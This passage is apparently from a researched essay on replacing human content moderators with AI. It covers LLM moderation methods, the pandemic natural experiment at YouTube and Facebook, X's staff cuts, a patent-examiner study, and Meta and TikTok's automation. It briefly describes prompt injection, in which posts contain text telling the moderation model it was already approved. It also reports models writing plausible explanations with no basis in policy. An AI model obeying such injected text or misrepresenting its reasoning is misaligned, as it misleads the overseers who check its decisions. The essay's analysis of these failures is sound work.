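where q is the prompt, y is the verdict and r is one possible line of reasoning. Suppose that three runs out of four give the insult a 99% probability of breaking the rules and the fourth gives 2%. The average is about 75%, which marks the post as doubtful, although every single run looked certain. In their tests, four runs brought nearly all the benefit.

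They also tried having the model give a first verdict, check specific facts such as whether the post contains a link, and then give a final verdict. On one task, with the threshold set so that 90% of flagged items were real violations, this raised the share of violations caught from 5% to 59%. How developers extract the score can matter a great deal, even with the same model.

A language model can also give reasons, which an older classifier cannot. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) asks the model for a short explanation and exact quotations from the policy, but only after the model has made its decision, so the explanation may not describe how the model reached it. Liu and colleagues found that the reasoning a model writes before its verdict can be unreliable too. When they rewarded a model only for correct labels, its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer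 than 50. Models that had first learned from worked examples kept writing full explanations, but some of these were plausible arguments for the right label with no basis in the policy. Also rewarding the quality of the reasoning improved both the reasoning and the labels. A moderator who checks a decision by reading the model's explanation could still approve a mistake because it is well argued.

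### From GPT-4 to open safety models

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) described an early version of this approach. Policy experts wrote a rule and labelled a small set of examples. GPT-4, then the company's leading model, labelled the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differed, the experts asked GPT-4 for its reasons, looked for ambiguity in the rule and rewrote it. They repeated this until they were satisfied, and could then use GPT-4's labels to train a smaller, cheaper model to do most of the work. OpenAI said this cut the policy cycle from months to hours. GPT-4 is long out of date, but it is still useful to treat a disagreement as a sign that the rule, as well as the model, may be at fault.

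OpenAI's own replacement is Safety Reasoner, which the company trained by rewarding it for matching experts' judgements. In October 2025, OpenAI released two models that work the same way, under the name gpt-oss-safeguard. They are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and each user supplies the policy. A video game forum, for example, could write its own rules about discussing cheats. The models handle only text, and the language tests in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) covered ordinary chat, not moderation. Meta reportedly used Google's Gemini models, trained partly on past human decisions on appeals, before telling staff to switch to its own Muse Spark, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026).

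OpenAI still uses older kinds of classifiers. It acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning about every post takes too much time and computing power. For subjects such as self-harm, the company first runs a small, fast classifier to pick out anything possibly relevant, then applies Safety Reasoner to what it finds. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of all the computing power in some of its product launches.

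Supplying the policy in a prompt also creates weaknesses that a classifier doesn't have. A user can include text in a post that is meant to instruct the model, such as a claim that moderators have already approved it. A platform that rents a general-purpose model also depends on the developer, whose instructions take priority over the platform's. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) concludes that the method isn't stable enough on its own and needs thorough evaluation. *Case as Judge* proposes deciding new posts by comparing them with stored precedents. Staff would then change a policy by relabelling the precedents, which avoids a prompt's sensitivity to wording but requires someone to keep the collection up to date.

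### The work left for people

The companies plan to move people from deciding ordinary cases to running the system that decides them. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), experts would stay in charge of writing the rules and of designing, training and evaluating the AI. People would also keep a key role in the decisions with the gravest consequences, such as appeals against the loss of an account and reports to the police. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025) reported that Meta also uses language models to clear posts that almost certainly break no rule, which Meta says leaves reviewers more time for posts that are more likely to break the rules.

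This is close to what Griffin and Stallman wanted, but a company can adopt their smaller workforce without the better pay and training.

AI may also take over writing the rules. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) describes a system that researches and drafts a moderation policy from a one-sentence description. On a set of advertisements, its drafts did nearly as well as expert-written sections in several subject areas. The researchers measured this by how accurately a moderation model sorted the advertisements when given the draft. Such a test needs correct answers to compare with, so someone still has to decide which advertisements are acceptable, and that decision is harder to hand over to AI than the drafting.

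### What the argument assumes

Meta's promise to deploy AI only where it does better means little unless the company can measure errors reliably. It estimates that about one in ten of its removals is wrong, and that wrong removals make up less than 0.1% of everything people post, which could still be up to 100 million for every 100 billion items. These estimates depend on how people label the samples. At the end of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributed to better reviewer training and procedures that changed how staff labelled the samples.

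Meta now also uses AI to help measure prevalence. This makes larger samples affordable, but it is risky if the measuring model and the enforcing model share a weakness. If neither detects a new insult, posts containing it stay up and are counted as harmless in the official figure. Only an audit sample labelled independently by people who know the insult would reveal the problem.

The plan also requires someone, or some software, to recognise the hard cases. A confidence score can identify posts that the model classifies with low confidence, but not those it gets wrong with high confidence. It also matters who classifies the cases. When Meta automated a different kind of review, the risk assessment of new product features, it told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions. Internal documents showed that it was considering automation for youth safety and AI safety too, and that product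 teams would usually choose whether to request a human review. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, said that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. Meta said it audits the automated decisions. Those audits matter most where the people who classify a case as easy also benefit from a quick approval.

Finally, the remaining reviewers must stay skilled. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained by trial and error on a few hundred expert labels often matched one trained conventionally on tens of thousands. A few experts can therefore shape millions of decisions, including through their mistakes. But the plan removes most of the ordinary cases such experts used to practise on.

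### Whether the real reason is cost

Critics suspect that the companies mainly want to save money. People familiar with Meta's plans told the Financial Times that the change would save billions of dollars and help pay for the company's AI investments, according to heise. A week before the March announcement, Reuters had reported that Meta planned to lay off 20% or more of its workforce to offset those investments, as RTÉ noted. Meta denies that cost is the reason and cites tests in which its models made fewer mistakes than people and found more violations. It also says that users can appeal decisions they think are wrong (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

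TikTok responded to the same suspicion in 2024 by saying it expected to spend $2 billion on trust and safety that year. Its London cuts were only partly due to automation. A spokesperson told the news agency AFP that the company was concentrating its operations in fewer locations, and some of the work was to move elsewhere, according to a report carried by SpaceDaily. The advantages of AI cannot justify cuts that only move work from one person to another.

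A company that wants to save money has a reason to choose favourable tests and deploy the system early. Its claims about quality may still be true, since a cheaper system can also be more accurate. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, accepts that AI helps with moderation at scale. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board asks for independent oversight whether people or machines do the moderating, and urges Meta to publish its test results. A convincing test would give the same randomly chosen posts to the AI and to reviewers with enough time, and have independent experts mark both sets of decisions without knowing which was which.

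## What happened when platforms suddenly lost reviewers

Between 2017 and 2019 the large platforms hired many people to deal with abuse and extremist material. YouTube announced in December 2017 that it was expanding this work, and by 2020 it had a team of 10,000 people filtering content, according to a Financial Times article quoted in *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020). In March 2020 the pandemic abruptly forced many of these people to leave their desks.

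The months that followed are the closest thing to a natural experiment on a shortage of reviewers, because the reviewers left for a reason unrelated to how well they or the software were working. The experiment was imperfect because lockdowns also changed what people posted, and the platforms kept changing their software. But Facebook and YouTube responded differently, and both published quarterly figures. Both also expected mistakes. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told reporters that automated review might make the company "a little less effective in the near term", as Michigan Public (2020) reported.

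### YouTube's wider net

YouTube chose to remove too much rather than too little. It let its software take down videos that nobody had checked, and it accepted the lowest accuracy for violent extremism and child safety. To soften the effect on creators, it mostly stopped issuing strikes (penalties that can eventually lead to someone losing their channel) for removals without human review.

YouTube removed 6.1 million videos in the first quarter of 2020 and 11.4 million in the second, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020). Appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, and reinstatements from 41,000 to 161,000. Uploaders therefore won about 25% of appeals in the first quarter and 50% in the second. Reinstatements rose from 0.7% to 1.4% of all removals.

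Removals probably rose by 87%, from 6.1 million in the first quarter to 11.4 million, although YouTube describes the increase as "more than double". TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives 5.6 million for the first quarter, which would make YouTube's statement true, but that figure is probably a mistake. The marketing research firm WARC (2020) reported 6.1 million when the first-quarter data came out, and Google's log of later corrections, *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* (2025), lists no revision of that number.

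Even 87% exaggerates the effect of losing reviewers, because removals were unusually low in the first quarter of 2020, about two million below normal according to WARC. A Hungarian government page, *YouTube set a record in the second quarter of 2020* (2020), gives 9 million removals for the second quarter of 2019. The increase from that quarter to the same quarter of 2020 was about 27%.

If every wronged author appealed, only about 161,000 of the 11.4 million removals were wrong. If the authors who appealed were no more likely to have been wronged than those who didn't, about 5.6 million were wrong. Under the first assumption, by removing more videos YouTube caught about 5.2 million more violations than in the previous quarter and made 120,000 more mistakes. Under the second, it caught only 1.2 million more violations and made 4.1 million more mistakes. Both assumptions are extreme, but the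 published figures don't allow a much narrower estimate. Withholding strikes made wrongful removals less harmful, but it also gave authors less reason to appeal, so some mistakes probably went undetected.

The quarterly ratios are approximate because a reinstatement may concern a video removed in an earlier quarter, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. The overturn rate also depends heavily on who appeals. In a later quarter, YouTube removed 9.5 million videos and reinstated 72,301 of the 482,453 that uploaders appealed, or 15%. That rate was well below the 25% of early 2020, but reinstatements still made up 0.8% of removals because a larger share of uploaders had appealed.

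Some wrong removals also do more harm than others. TheWrap reported that removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, and footage that documents violence can look much like footage that promotes it. The Syrian Archive, a group that preserves evidence from the war in Syria, checks every month whether the human rights videos it tracks are still online. It told Sight Magazine that the share missing from YouTube had risen from 13% to 20% since the start of 2020. In May more than 350,000 videos were missing, including films of aerial attacks and protests, up from 200,000 a year earlier. Some of them may have broken YouTube's rules, and the count doesn't separate those from mistakes. An uploader who has fled or died cannot appeal, so losses like these barely affect the overturn rate.

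The extra automation did not obviously increase the share of removed videos that came down before people saw them, either. At the end of 2019, about 65% of the removed videos that software had flagged came down before anyone watched them, according to Google's log. In the second quarter of 2020, only 42% of all removed videos had no views, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation*. Software had flagged 95% of those videos, so the figure comparable to 65% was at most about 44%. One possible reason is that the broader automated flagging also caught older videos.

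By September YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, explained that the machines "couldn't be as precise as humans", Tubefilter reported. He was describing the classifiers of 2020, which could not read a written policy the way current language models can.

### Facebook's results by category

Facebook also sent its reviewers home in March and relied more on software, but its removals did not rise across the board. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2020) and a later report by the company's head of integrity, Guy Rosen (2020), *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*, give these numbers of items acted on, in millions:

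| Category | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 | Jul–Sep 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 | 22.5 | 22.1 |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 | 15.1 | 19.2 |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 | 9.5 | 12.4 |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 | 0.48 | 1.0 |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 | 0.28 | 1.3 |

On Facebook, the number of suicide and self-injury items the company acted on fell from 1.7 million to 911,000. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, attributes the drop in action on self-injury, and on child exploitation on Instagram, to the shortage of reviewers. Facebook relied heavily on people to judge this material, and their decisions also improved the software that finds identical and near-identical copies. If no reviewer judges a new image, the software can therefore miss many copies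 of it.

Rosen credits the increase in action on hate speech to better software. Early in the year, Facebook had expanded its automation in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian and improved detection in English, and in the spring it made further improvements in English, Spanish and Burmese. The share of this hate speech that software found before users reported it rose from 89% to 95%. Tubefilter wrote that Facebook, unlike YouTube, had erred towards removing less. That description fits self-injury content but not hate speech, where action more than doubled. The shortage of reviewers did the most damage where the software still depended on them.

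The Instagram figures are the best evidence that reviewers mattered, because action on both categories fell when reviewers left and recovered as some returned. The returning reviewers may not fully explain the recovery in action on self-injury content, though. Facebook also widened its policy to remove more types of graphic self-injury content, according to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024).

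The fall in Facebook's action on self-injury content is harder to interpret. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) reports that the company had acted on 5 million items in the last quarter of 2019, so most of the decline came before the first full quarter without reviewers. The figure of 911,000 was also too low. Meta later found that in 2020 it had filed some self-injury content under violent and graphic content, and it reclassified this material after regaining some manual review capacity in September. Part of the apparent drop was therefore a labelling error, but this cannot explain all of it, since action on violent and graphic content also fell by 40%.

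Enforcement was also incomplete before the reviewers left. In an experiment published in January 2020, Caitlin Carlson of Seattle University and a colleague reported 300 posts that they believed broke Facebook's rules. Facebook took down about half, according to Gizmodo, though some of the others may have been within the rules.

### Losing the measurements

The number of items a platform acts on depends on how many violations people post and how well the platform finds them:

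items acted on = violations × recall ÷ precision

The number of items Facebook acted on for hate speech rose by a factor of 2.3. If the number of violations and the precision stayed the same, recall must have risen a great deal, for example from 40% to 94%. But the increase would be the same if recall stayed constant and precision fell from 90% to 38%, in which case most of the 22.5 million items would have broken no rule. People may also have posted more hate speech during the lockdowns. Rosen's explanation that the software improved is plausible, but the count alone cannot confirm it.

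Prevalence figures would have helped, because a fall in hate speech's share of views would suggest that Facebook was catching more of it. But Facebook's first published prevalence figure for hate speech, 0.10% to 0.11% of views, was for the third quarter of 2020, so there was no earlier figure to compare. Facebook normally had prevalence figures for violent and graphic content and for adult nudity, but it could not calculate them in the second quarter, when its action on violent and graphic content fell by 40%. Rosen wrote that the company had put removing harmful content ahead of measurement.

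Appeals could have revealed a fall in precision, but Facebook often could not offer them. Users could still say that they disagreed with a decision, though Facebook told them in July that it probably would not review the content again. According to Gizmodo, appeals fell to almost nothing in every category. Facebook was still making many mistakes. Without any appeal, it restored 533,000 items that it had removed under its terrorism rules, about 6% of the 8.7 million items it acted on in that category during the quarter. This was a much larger share than YouTube reinstated.

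Losing the measurements matters as much as the extra errors because a platform needs the measurements to reduce those errors. If managers know that precision has fallen from 90% to 60%, they can raise the threshold for automatic removal or move reviewers to the affected queue. If they don't know, they have no reason to change anything, and the mistakes continue. They also cannot tell when the software has become good enough to work with fewer reviewers. Gaps in the data can outlast the shortage of reviewers. Meta left expressions of disagreement out of its appeal counts from early 2020 until early 2022, so those two years of data understate how often users objected.

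A platform short of reviewers could keep up some of this measurement with little work. One reviewer could check a random sample of 1,000 removals in a week or two, which is enough to estimate precision for one rule and language to within about three percentage points. Estimating prevalence takes far more labelling, so in a crisis the sample of removals is the first check to keep, especially if the platform is removing videos without human review, as YouTube did.

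### What X cut

Elon Musk bought Twitter, since renamed X, in late October 2022 and immediately halved its workforce, as *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) recounts. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, later used its legal powers to demand staffing figures from the company. Its report *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) compares staffing on the day before the takeover with staffing on 31 May 2023. Trust and safety staff, including contractors, fell by 30%, from 4,062 to 2,849. Engineers working on safety fell by 80%, from 279 to 55. Contract moderators fell by only 12%, from 2,613 to 2,305, while moderators employed directly by X fell from 107 to 51.

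X is a weaker test of losing reviewers than it first appears, because most of the people who judged individual posts stayed, while most of the engineers who worked on safety left. If moderation got worse, the loss of engineers is at least as likely a cause as the loss of moderators.

The median time X took to respond to a user's report of hateful conduct rose from 10 hours to 12 for posts and from 16 to 28 for direct messages. X had no automated tools to detect hateful conduct in direct messages, so detection there depended on users' reports. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) modelled the spread of illegal content online and found that exposure rises steeply with delay, and that after a couple of weeks removal makes almost no difference. Two extra hours can therefore matter for a post that is spreading fast. With a direct message, the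 recipient has already read the abuse, but a slow response leaves the sender free to continue.

The cuts in moderators may not fully explain the delay, since reports also became more frequent. X received about 865,000 reports of hateful conduct before the takeover and 830,000 after it, but the second period was two months shorter. The daily average rose 23%, from about 3,100 to 3,800. eSafety presents these as reports in Australia, whereas the staffing figures are global, so the load per moderator can't be calculated. If reports elsewhere grew at the same rate, each remaining moderator had about 40% more reports to handle.

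The share of reports that X upheld fell from 0.86% to 0.75%. With so many reports, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, and eSafety saw no significant change in how X treated reports. The share could have fallen because hurried moderators missed more violations, users sent in more unfounded reports, or X relaxed its rules. X was already rejecting more than 99% of reports before the takeover, so either nearly all of them were unfounded or X defined hateful conduct much more narrowly than its users did.

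### Hate speech after the takeover

Several research groups measured hate speech on X directly. *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023) followed users who had posted hateful tweets in October or November 2022. The proportion of hate speech in their posts quadrupled immediately after Musk bought the platform. It then fell, but still tended to rise above the previous month's peak.

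Arun, Chhatani and colleagues (2024), in *X-posing Free Speech*, collected about a million English tweets containing any of 32 slurs from the month before the takeover and the month after it. They report an increase of 33%, but their daily averages rose by only about 9%, from 15,337 tweets to 16,658. The smaller figure also fits the size of their dataset, so the larger one may be an average across slurs, some of which rose much more than others. The spread of hateful posts changed more than their number. In a network of users who retweeted such posts, the average number of new connections per day rose from 1,793 to 4,814.

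*X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, provides the longest record, from January 2022 to June 2023. The researchers sampled posts containing known slurs in random five-minute intervals and used a classifier to discard those that were probably harmless. To check the result, they read 100 of the remaining posts and judged 91 clearly harmful. The weekly number of hateful posts was about 50% higher after Musk bought the platform, while a sample of ordinary English posts grew by only 8%. Leaving out the worst week reduced the increase in hateful posts to 44%. Likes on hateful posts rose by 70%, which is hard to reconcile with Musk's claim that fewer people were seeing them.

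Hate speech on X almost certainly increased, but the staff cuts may not have caused it. Hickey and colleagues found that the rise began just before Musk took over, while the old staff were still in place. They suggest that users may have anticipated looser moderation, and also mention the American midterm elections that November. They decline to attribute the increase to any particular change at the company.

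In November 2022, Musk's company also announced that it was restoring accounts it had previously banned. *Content Moderation Futures* puts the number at more than 6,000, but its source appears to be eSafety, which understands its figure of 6,103 to cover only Australia. Media reports suggested a total of 62,000. X had suspended 194 of the 6,103 accounts for hateful conduct. It said it had assessed the risk of every restored account, but it gave none of them extra scrutiny afterwards. A platform that readmits people it banned for hate speech should expect more hate speech, even with a full staff.

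In April 2023, X also deleted protections for transgender people from its hateful conduct policy. Posts with transphobic slurs rose by 260% over the whole study period, compared with 42% for racist posts and 30% for homophobic ones. A general shortage of reviewers would probably have affected these categories more evenly. The difference suggests the influence of the rule change and of outside events, such as the boycott of a beer brand that had featured a transgender woman in an advertisement.

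Even the date of a removal can be uncertain. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined tweets from September 2022 but did not check which had disappeared until February 2023. By then, Twitter's new management had reduced moderation capacity and relaxed the rules. The study argues most of the removals probably happened under the old team, but it cannot date them individually. To isolate the effect of staffing, researchers would need a case in which reviewers had less time but the rules stayed the same.

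### Patent examiners with less time

The United States patent office sets the number of hours an examiner should spend on an application according to the technology and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts that time by roughly 10% to 15%. In artificial intelligence, for example, an examiner at grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours per application and one at GS-14 gets 23.4, though the same law applies to both.

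Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these promotions to study what less time does to decisions. They collected 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onwards and decided by July 2012, and matched them to about 9,000 examiners. A simple comparison of senior and junior examiners would mislead, because lenient examiners might be more likely to win promotion. The study therefore compares each examiner with the same person at other grades. In simplified form, its model is

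chance of a grant = examiner + year + pay grade + experience

where each term stands for that factor's estimated effect. The examiner term absorbs lasting differences between people, and the year term absorbs changes that affect the whole office. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners should not be receiving systematically better inventions.

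Grant rates rose with every promotion. An examiner's grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher at GS-14 than at GS-7, a large difference given the overall grant rate of 68%. Controlling for years of experience reduced the difference to 10.3 points. Examiners with less time also searched less for earlier inventions and were less likely to reject applications as obvious, a type of rejection that takes especially long to prepare. By law, an examiner who cannot state a reason to refuse a patent must grant it, so less search time leads to more patents.

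Promotion also weakens supervision, but that can't explain the whole rise in grant rates. Examiners can approve applications without a colleague's signature only at the last two steps, and grant rates had already risen at the earlier ones. Frakes and Wasserman also found no change in bonuses or work credits that would reward granting more patents.

The additional grants were not necessarily mistakes, because junior examiners might have been too strict. To test this, the study looked at inventions whose owners had also applied to the European and Japanese patent offices, which have similar requirements but spend more on each application. Those offices were less likely to grant patents for inventions that American examiners had approved after promotions that reduced their review time. This suggests that the additional patents were of below-average quality, though the evidence is indirect because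 nobody re-examined the American patents.

Frakes and Wasserman calculate that giving every examiner the hours of a GS-7 examiner would lower the office's grant rate by about 14 percentage points. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports a later estimate that doubling examination time would lower it by 19 points. These projections are less certain than the main result because they assume that examiners across the office would respond to gaining time as individual examiners responded to losing it.

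The study is better evidence than the record of X that too little time per case makes review worse, because it separates the effect of time from the effects of changes in rules and staff. It cannot be used to estimate the size of the effect in content moderation, since examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application and a moderator may spend seconds on a post. Moderators may also err in a different direction, because they can often remove a post as easily as leave it up.

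## What happened when Meta and TikTok replaced reviewers with AI

In 2020 the platforms lost their reviewers without warning. Meta and TikTok have since cut reviewers by choice, with time to prepare and much better software. If quality still fell, that would be stronger evidence against AI review than the mistakes made during the pandemic. The evidence on quality comes from the companies' own statistics, employees, users and a European appeals body.

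### Meta's move to AI review

Meta loosened its enforcement before it replaced reviewers. In January 2025 it announced steps to allow more speech, then focused its automatic detection mainly on illegal content and the most severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and scams. By the middle of the year it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Part of that drop probably came from removing fewer posts overall, since a platform that does so also tends to remove fewer posts that broke no rules. Social Media Today noted that Meta was also taking less action against hateful content and dangerous organisations. Comparing Meta's moderation in 2024 with 2026 would therefore mix the effects of AI with those of looser enforcement, so late 2025 is a fairer starting point.

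Meta then shifted review work to language models quickly. In December 2025 it was still describing tests, including one in which the models detected celebrity impersonation better than its existing software and reviewers did. In March 2026 it announced that it would rely less on outside contractors. By June, language models were handling about half of the review requests that had previously gone to people, and Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. These figures come from a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. The Decoder dates the change to 2025, but a Chinese summary of the same report, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), dates it to 2026, which fits better with Meta's December account.

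Automating half of the requests doesn't necessarily halve reviewers' work. If half of the requests take 20 seconds each and the other half take 100, automating the quick half saves only 17% of reviewers' time. If the company then cuts staff by half, the remaining reviewers have much less time for each difficult case.

Meta laid off 8,000 employees in the months after the March announcement. According to eDiscovery Today's *Meta's Automated AI Moderation Systems Are the Latest to Go Rogue* (2026), the layoffs included almost the entire team that decided which accounts to ban and handled appeals. Contractors lost work too. AI may not explain all of these cuts. Umar Ruhi, a professor at the University of Ottawa, sees a mixture of real restructuring around AI and "AI-washing", in which companies blame AI for job cuts they are making for other reasons.

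### Meta's tests and its employees' accounts

Meta says its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average when they enforce its rules, and find 10% more violations. Both figures are relative, and Meta does not give the baselines needed to interpret them. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If the 13% refers to the number of mistakes, the AI wrongly removes 87 posts and catches 990 violations instead of 900. If it refers to the share of removals that are wrong, that share falls from 10% to 8.7%, but because the AI removes more posts in total, it still wrongly removes about 94, only 6% fewer than the human reviewers.

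The averages also hide differences between types of content. In Meta's early tests, AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If the averages include results like these, the gains for other types of content must be smaller, and AI may do worse than people on some of them.

It is also unclear which model the figures describe. Meta cited the same 13% and 10% in June, July and November, and in November it called them the results of its "latest tests". Yet it was already switching from Gemini to Muse Spark in June. The two models could have scored the same, but Meta should say which one it tested.

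Meta says the tests compare the AI's decisions with those of the company's most experienced reviewers. Meta's description does not cover which languages the tests included, whether missing a death threat counted for more than missing a nude photograph, or how much time the human reviewers had. Time matters because the patent study found that the same person decides differently with less of it. A model that beats hurried reviewers may be a good replacement for them and still be worse than reviewers with enough time.

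In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that the company's moderation AI struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and removed legitimate posts. Layoffs had cut some moderation groups by half or two-thirds, according to bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), and employees called what remained "skeleton teams". One employee, quoted by Harrison Dupré, said that even people who know someone at Meta now find it hard to reach anyone who can help with a complicated case. Another had repeatedly tried to contact teams that no longer existed.

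Employees are well placed to report how many colleagues are left and how hard it is to get a decision corrected. They are less able to judge the error rate, because they mostly hear about decisions that went wrong, and some may fear for their jobs. Their account could be true even if Meta's test results are right, because users can be worse off with a more accurate AI if fewer mistakes are corrected. Suppose reviewers used to make 100 mistakes and colleagues corrected 50 of them after complaints. If AI makes 87 mistakes but the smaller teams can correct only 20, 67 remain instead of 50.

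Camille Hanson and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 Meta flagged both accounts for deletion over alleged fraud. A week after she appealed, Meta turned her down and told her she could not request another review, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026), which describes the appeal as automated. Meta says people make the final decision on appeals against the loss of an account. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let people review appeals.

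Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the New York Times asked about. Those bans are therefore not evidence against the new models, but the reply does not explain why the appeals process failed to correct the mistakes. Hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, and Meta then banned them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the newspaper intervened.

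Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. But the group can only record the takedowns it hears about, and growing publicity may have brought it more reports. The count also doesn't show how many of the accounts broke a rule.

### TikTok's smaller staff in Europe

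TikTok's cuts are easier to follow because EU law requires large platforms to report how many moderators they have. TikTok had 6,354 EU moderators in the first half of 2024, according to *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024). By the first half of 2026 it had 3,738, a fall of 41% (Social Media Today, 2026). Most of the fall came before 2026, and TikTok added 64 moderators in the latest half-year. Its audience grew throughout, and the number of monthly EU users per moderator rose from roughly 22,000 at the end of 2023 to about 51,000 by 2026.

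The totals don't show which languages lost moderators. In 2024, before the large cuts, TikTok was already reducing its number of moderators for English, French and German while adding staff who were not assigned to a language. It had nobody dedicated to Maltese or Irish.

TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, 93.8% of them without human review. In the first half of 2026 it removed about 104 million, 94.1% of them automatically. For the earlier period, TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions were correct, as Social Media Today (2026) recounts. The other 2.4% is a large number of mistakes:

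112 million × 0.938 × 0.024 ≈ 2.5 million

That is nearly 14,000 wrong removals a day, or five or six per working day for each of TikTok's EU moderators. They could easily correct that many if they knew which removals were wrong, but the errors are spread among 105 million automated removals, so moderators depend on users to appeal.

TikTok's worldwide figures suggest a higher error rate. In the third quarter of 2025, it removed 204.5 million videos and reinstated 8.95 million after further review, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* gives 175.3 million and 8.36 million for the fourth quarter. Across both quarters, TikTok reversed about 4.6% of its video removals. If the same rate applied to automated removals in the EU, there would be 4.8 million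 mistakes instead of 2.5 million. Both rates could be right, since the worldwide one includes human decisions and the EU total includes comments, which may be easier to judge than videos. But some wronged users never appeal, so reinstatements probably understate the number of mistakes.

TikTok's accuracy figures are not comparable over time, so they don't establish that accuracy fell as it automated more. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gave an accuracy rate of 99.2% on 27.8 million removals for the first half of 2025. Compared directly with the later 97.6%, this would mean that the error rate tripled in six months. But in between, TikTok began to count removed comments, as Global Dating Insights' *TikTok* notes, and the EU introduced standard reporting templates. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) lists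 TikTok's figures in the new format as 97.6% for precision and 91.8% for accuracy. The earlier 99.2% may therefore have measured something else.

TikTok's recall figure of 93.8% is even harder to interpret. It would mean that TikTok misses only about one violation in sixteen, but it is identical to the share of removals TikTok made automatically. TikTok may have divided its automated removals by all its removals, in which case the figure leaves out every violation that both software and moderators missed. TikTok also broke these figures down by country, although the law requires them by language. Its totals are uncertain too, because TikTok reported 259 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms, but the EU's public database contains only 169 million for the same half-year.

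### What an outside appeals body found

Under the Digital Services Act, EU users can take a dispute with a platform to an independent body, whose decisions are not binding. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, was founded with a grant from the trust that runs Meta's Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn From the First Digital Services Act*. The centre judges each case by the platform's own rules, so Meta's decision to allow more speech should not by itself count as an error.

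Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. In that year it examined 1,433 posts that users had reported as hate speech and platforms had left up. It disagreed with the platform in 70% of cases:

| Platform | Posts examined | Decisions reversed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 291 | 242 | 83% |
| Instagram | 565 | 418 | 74% |
| Facebook | 385 | 235 | 61% |
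| YouTube | 192 | 111 | 58% |

This overturn rate covers only disputed decisions, so it doesn't mean that platforms wrongly reject 70% of hate speech reports. Campaign groups bring many of the cases and have good reason to pick strong ones. The Centre examined roughly 2,160 disputes about posts of any kind that platforms had left up, and three groups that fight hate speech brought more than 1,000 of them. Suppose a platform receives 100 reports and wrongly rejects five. If campaigners contest those five and two correct decisions, the Centre will reverse 71% of the contested decisions, even though the platform got 95% of all its decisions right. Differences between platforms' overturn rates may also reflect who complained about which platform.

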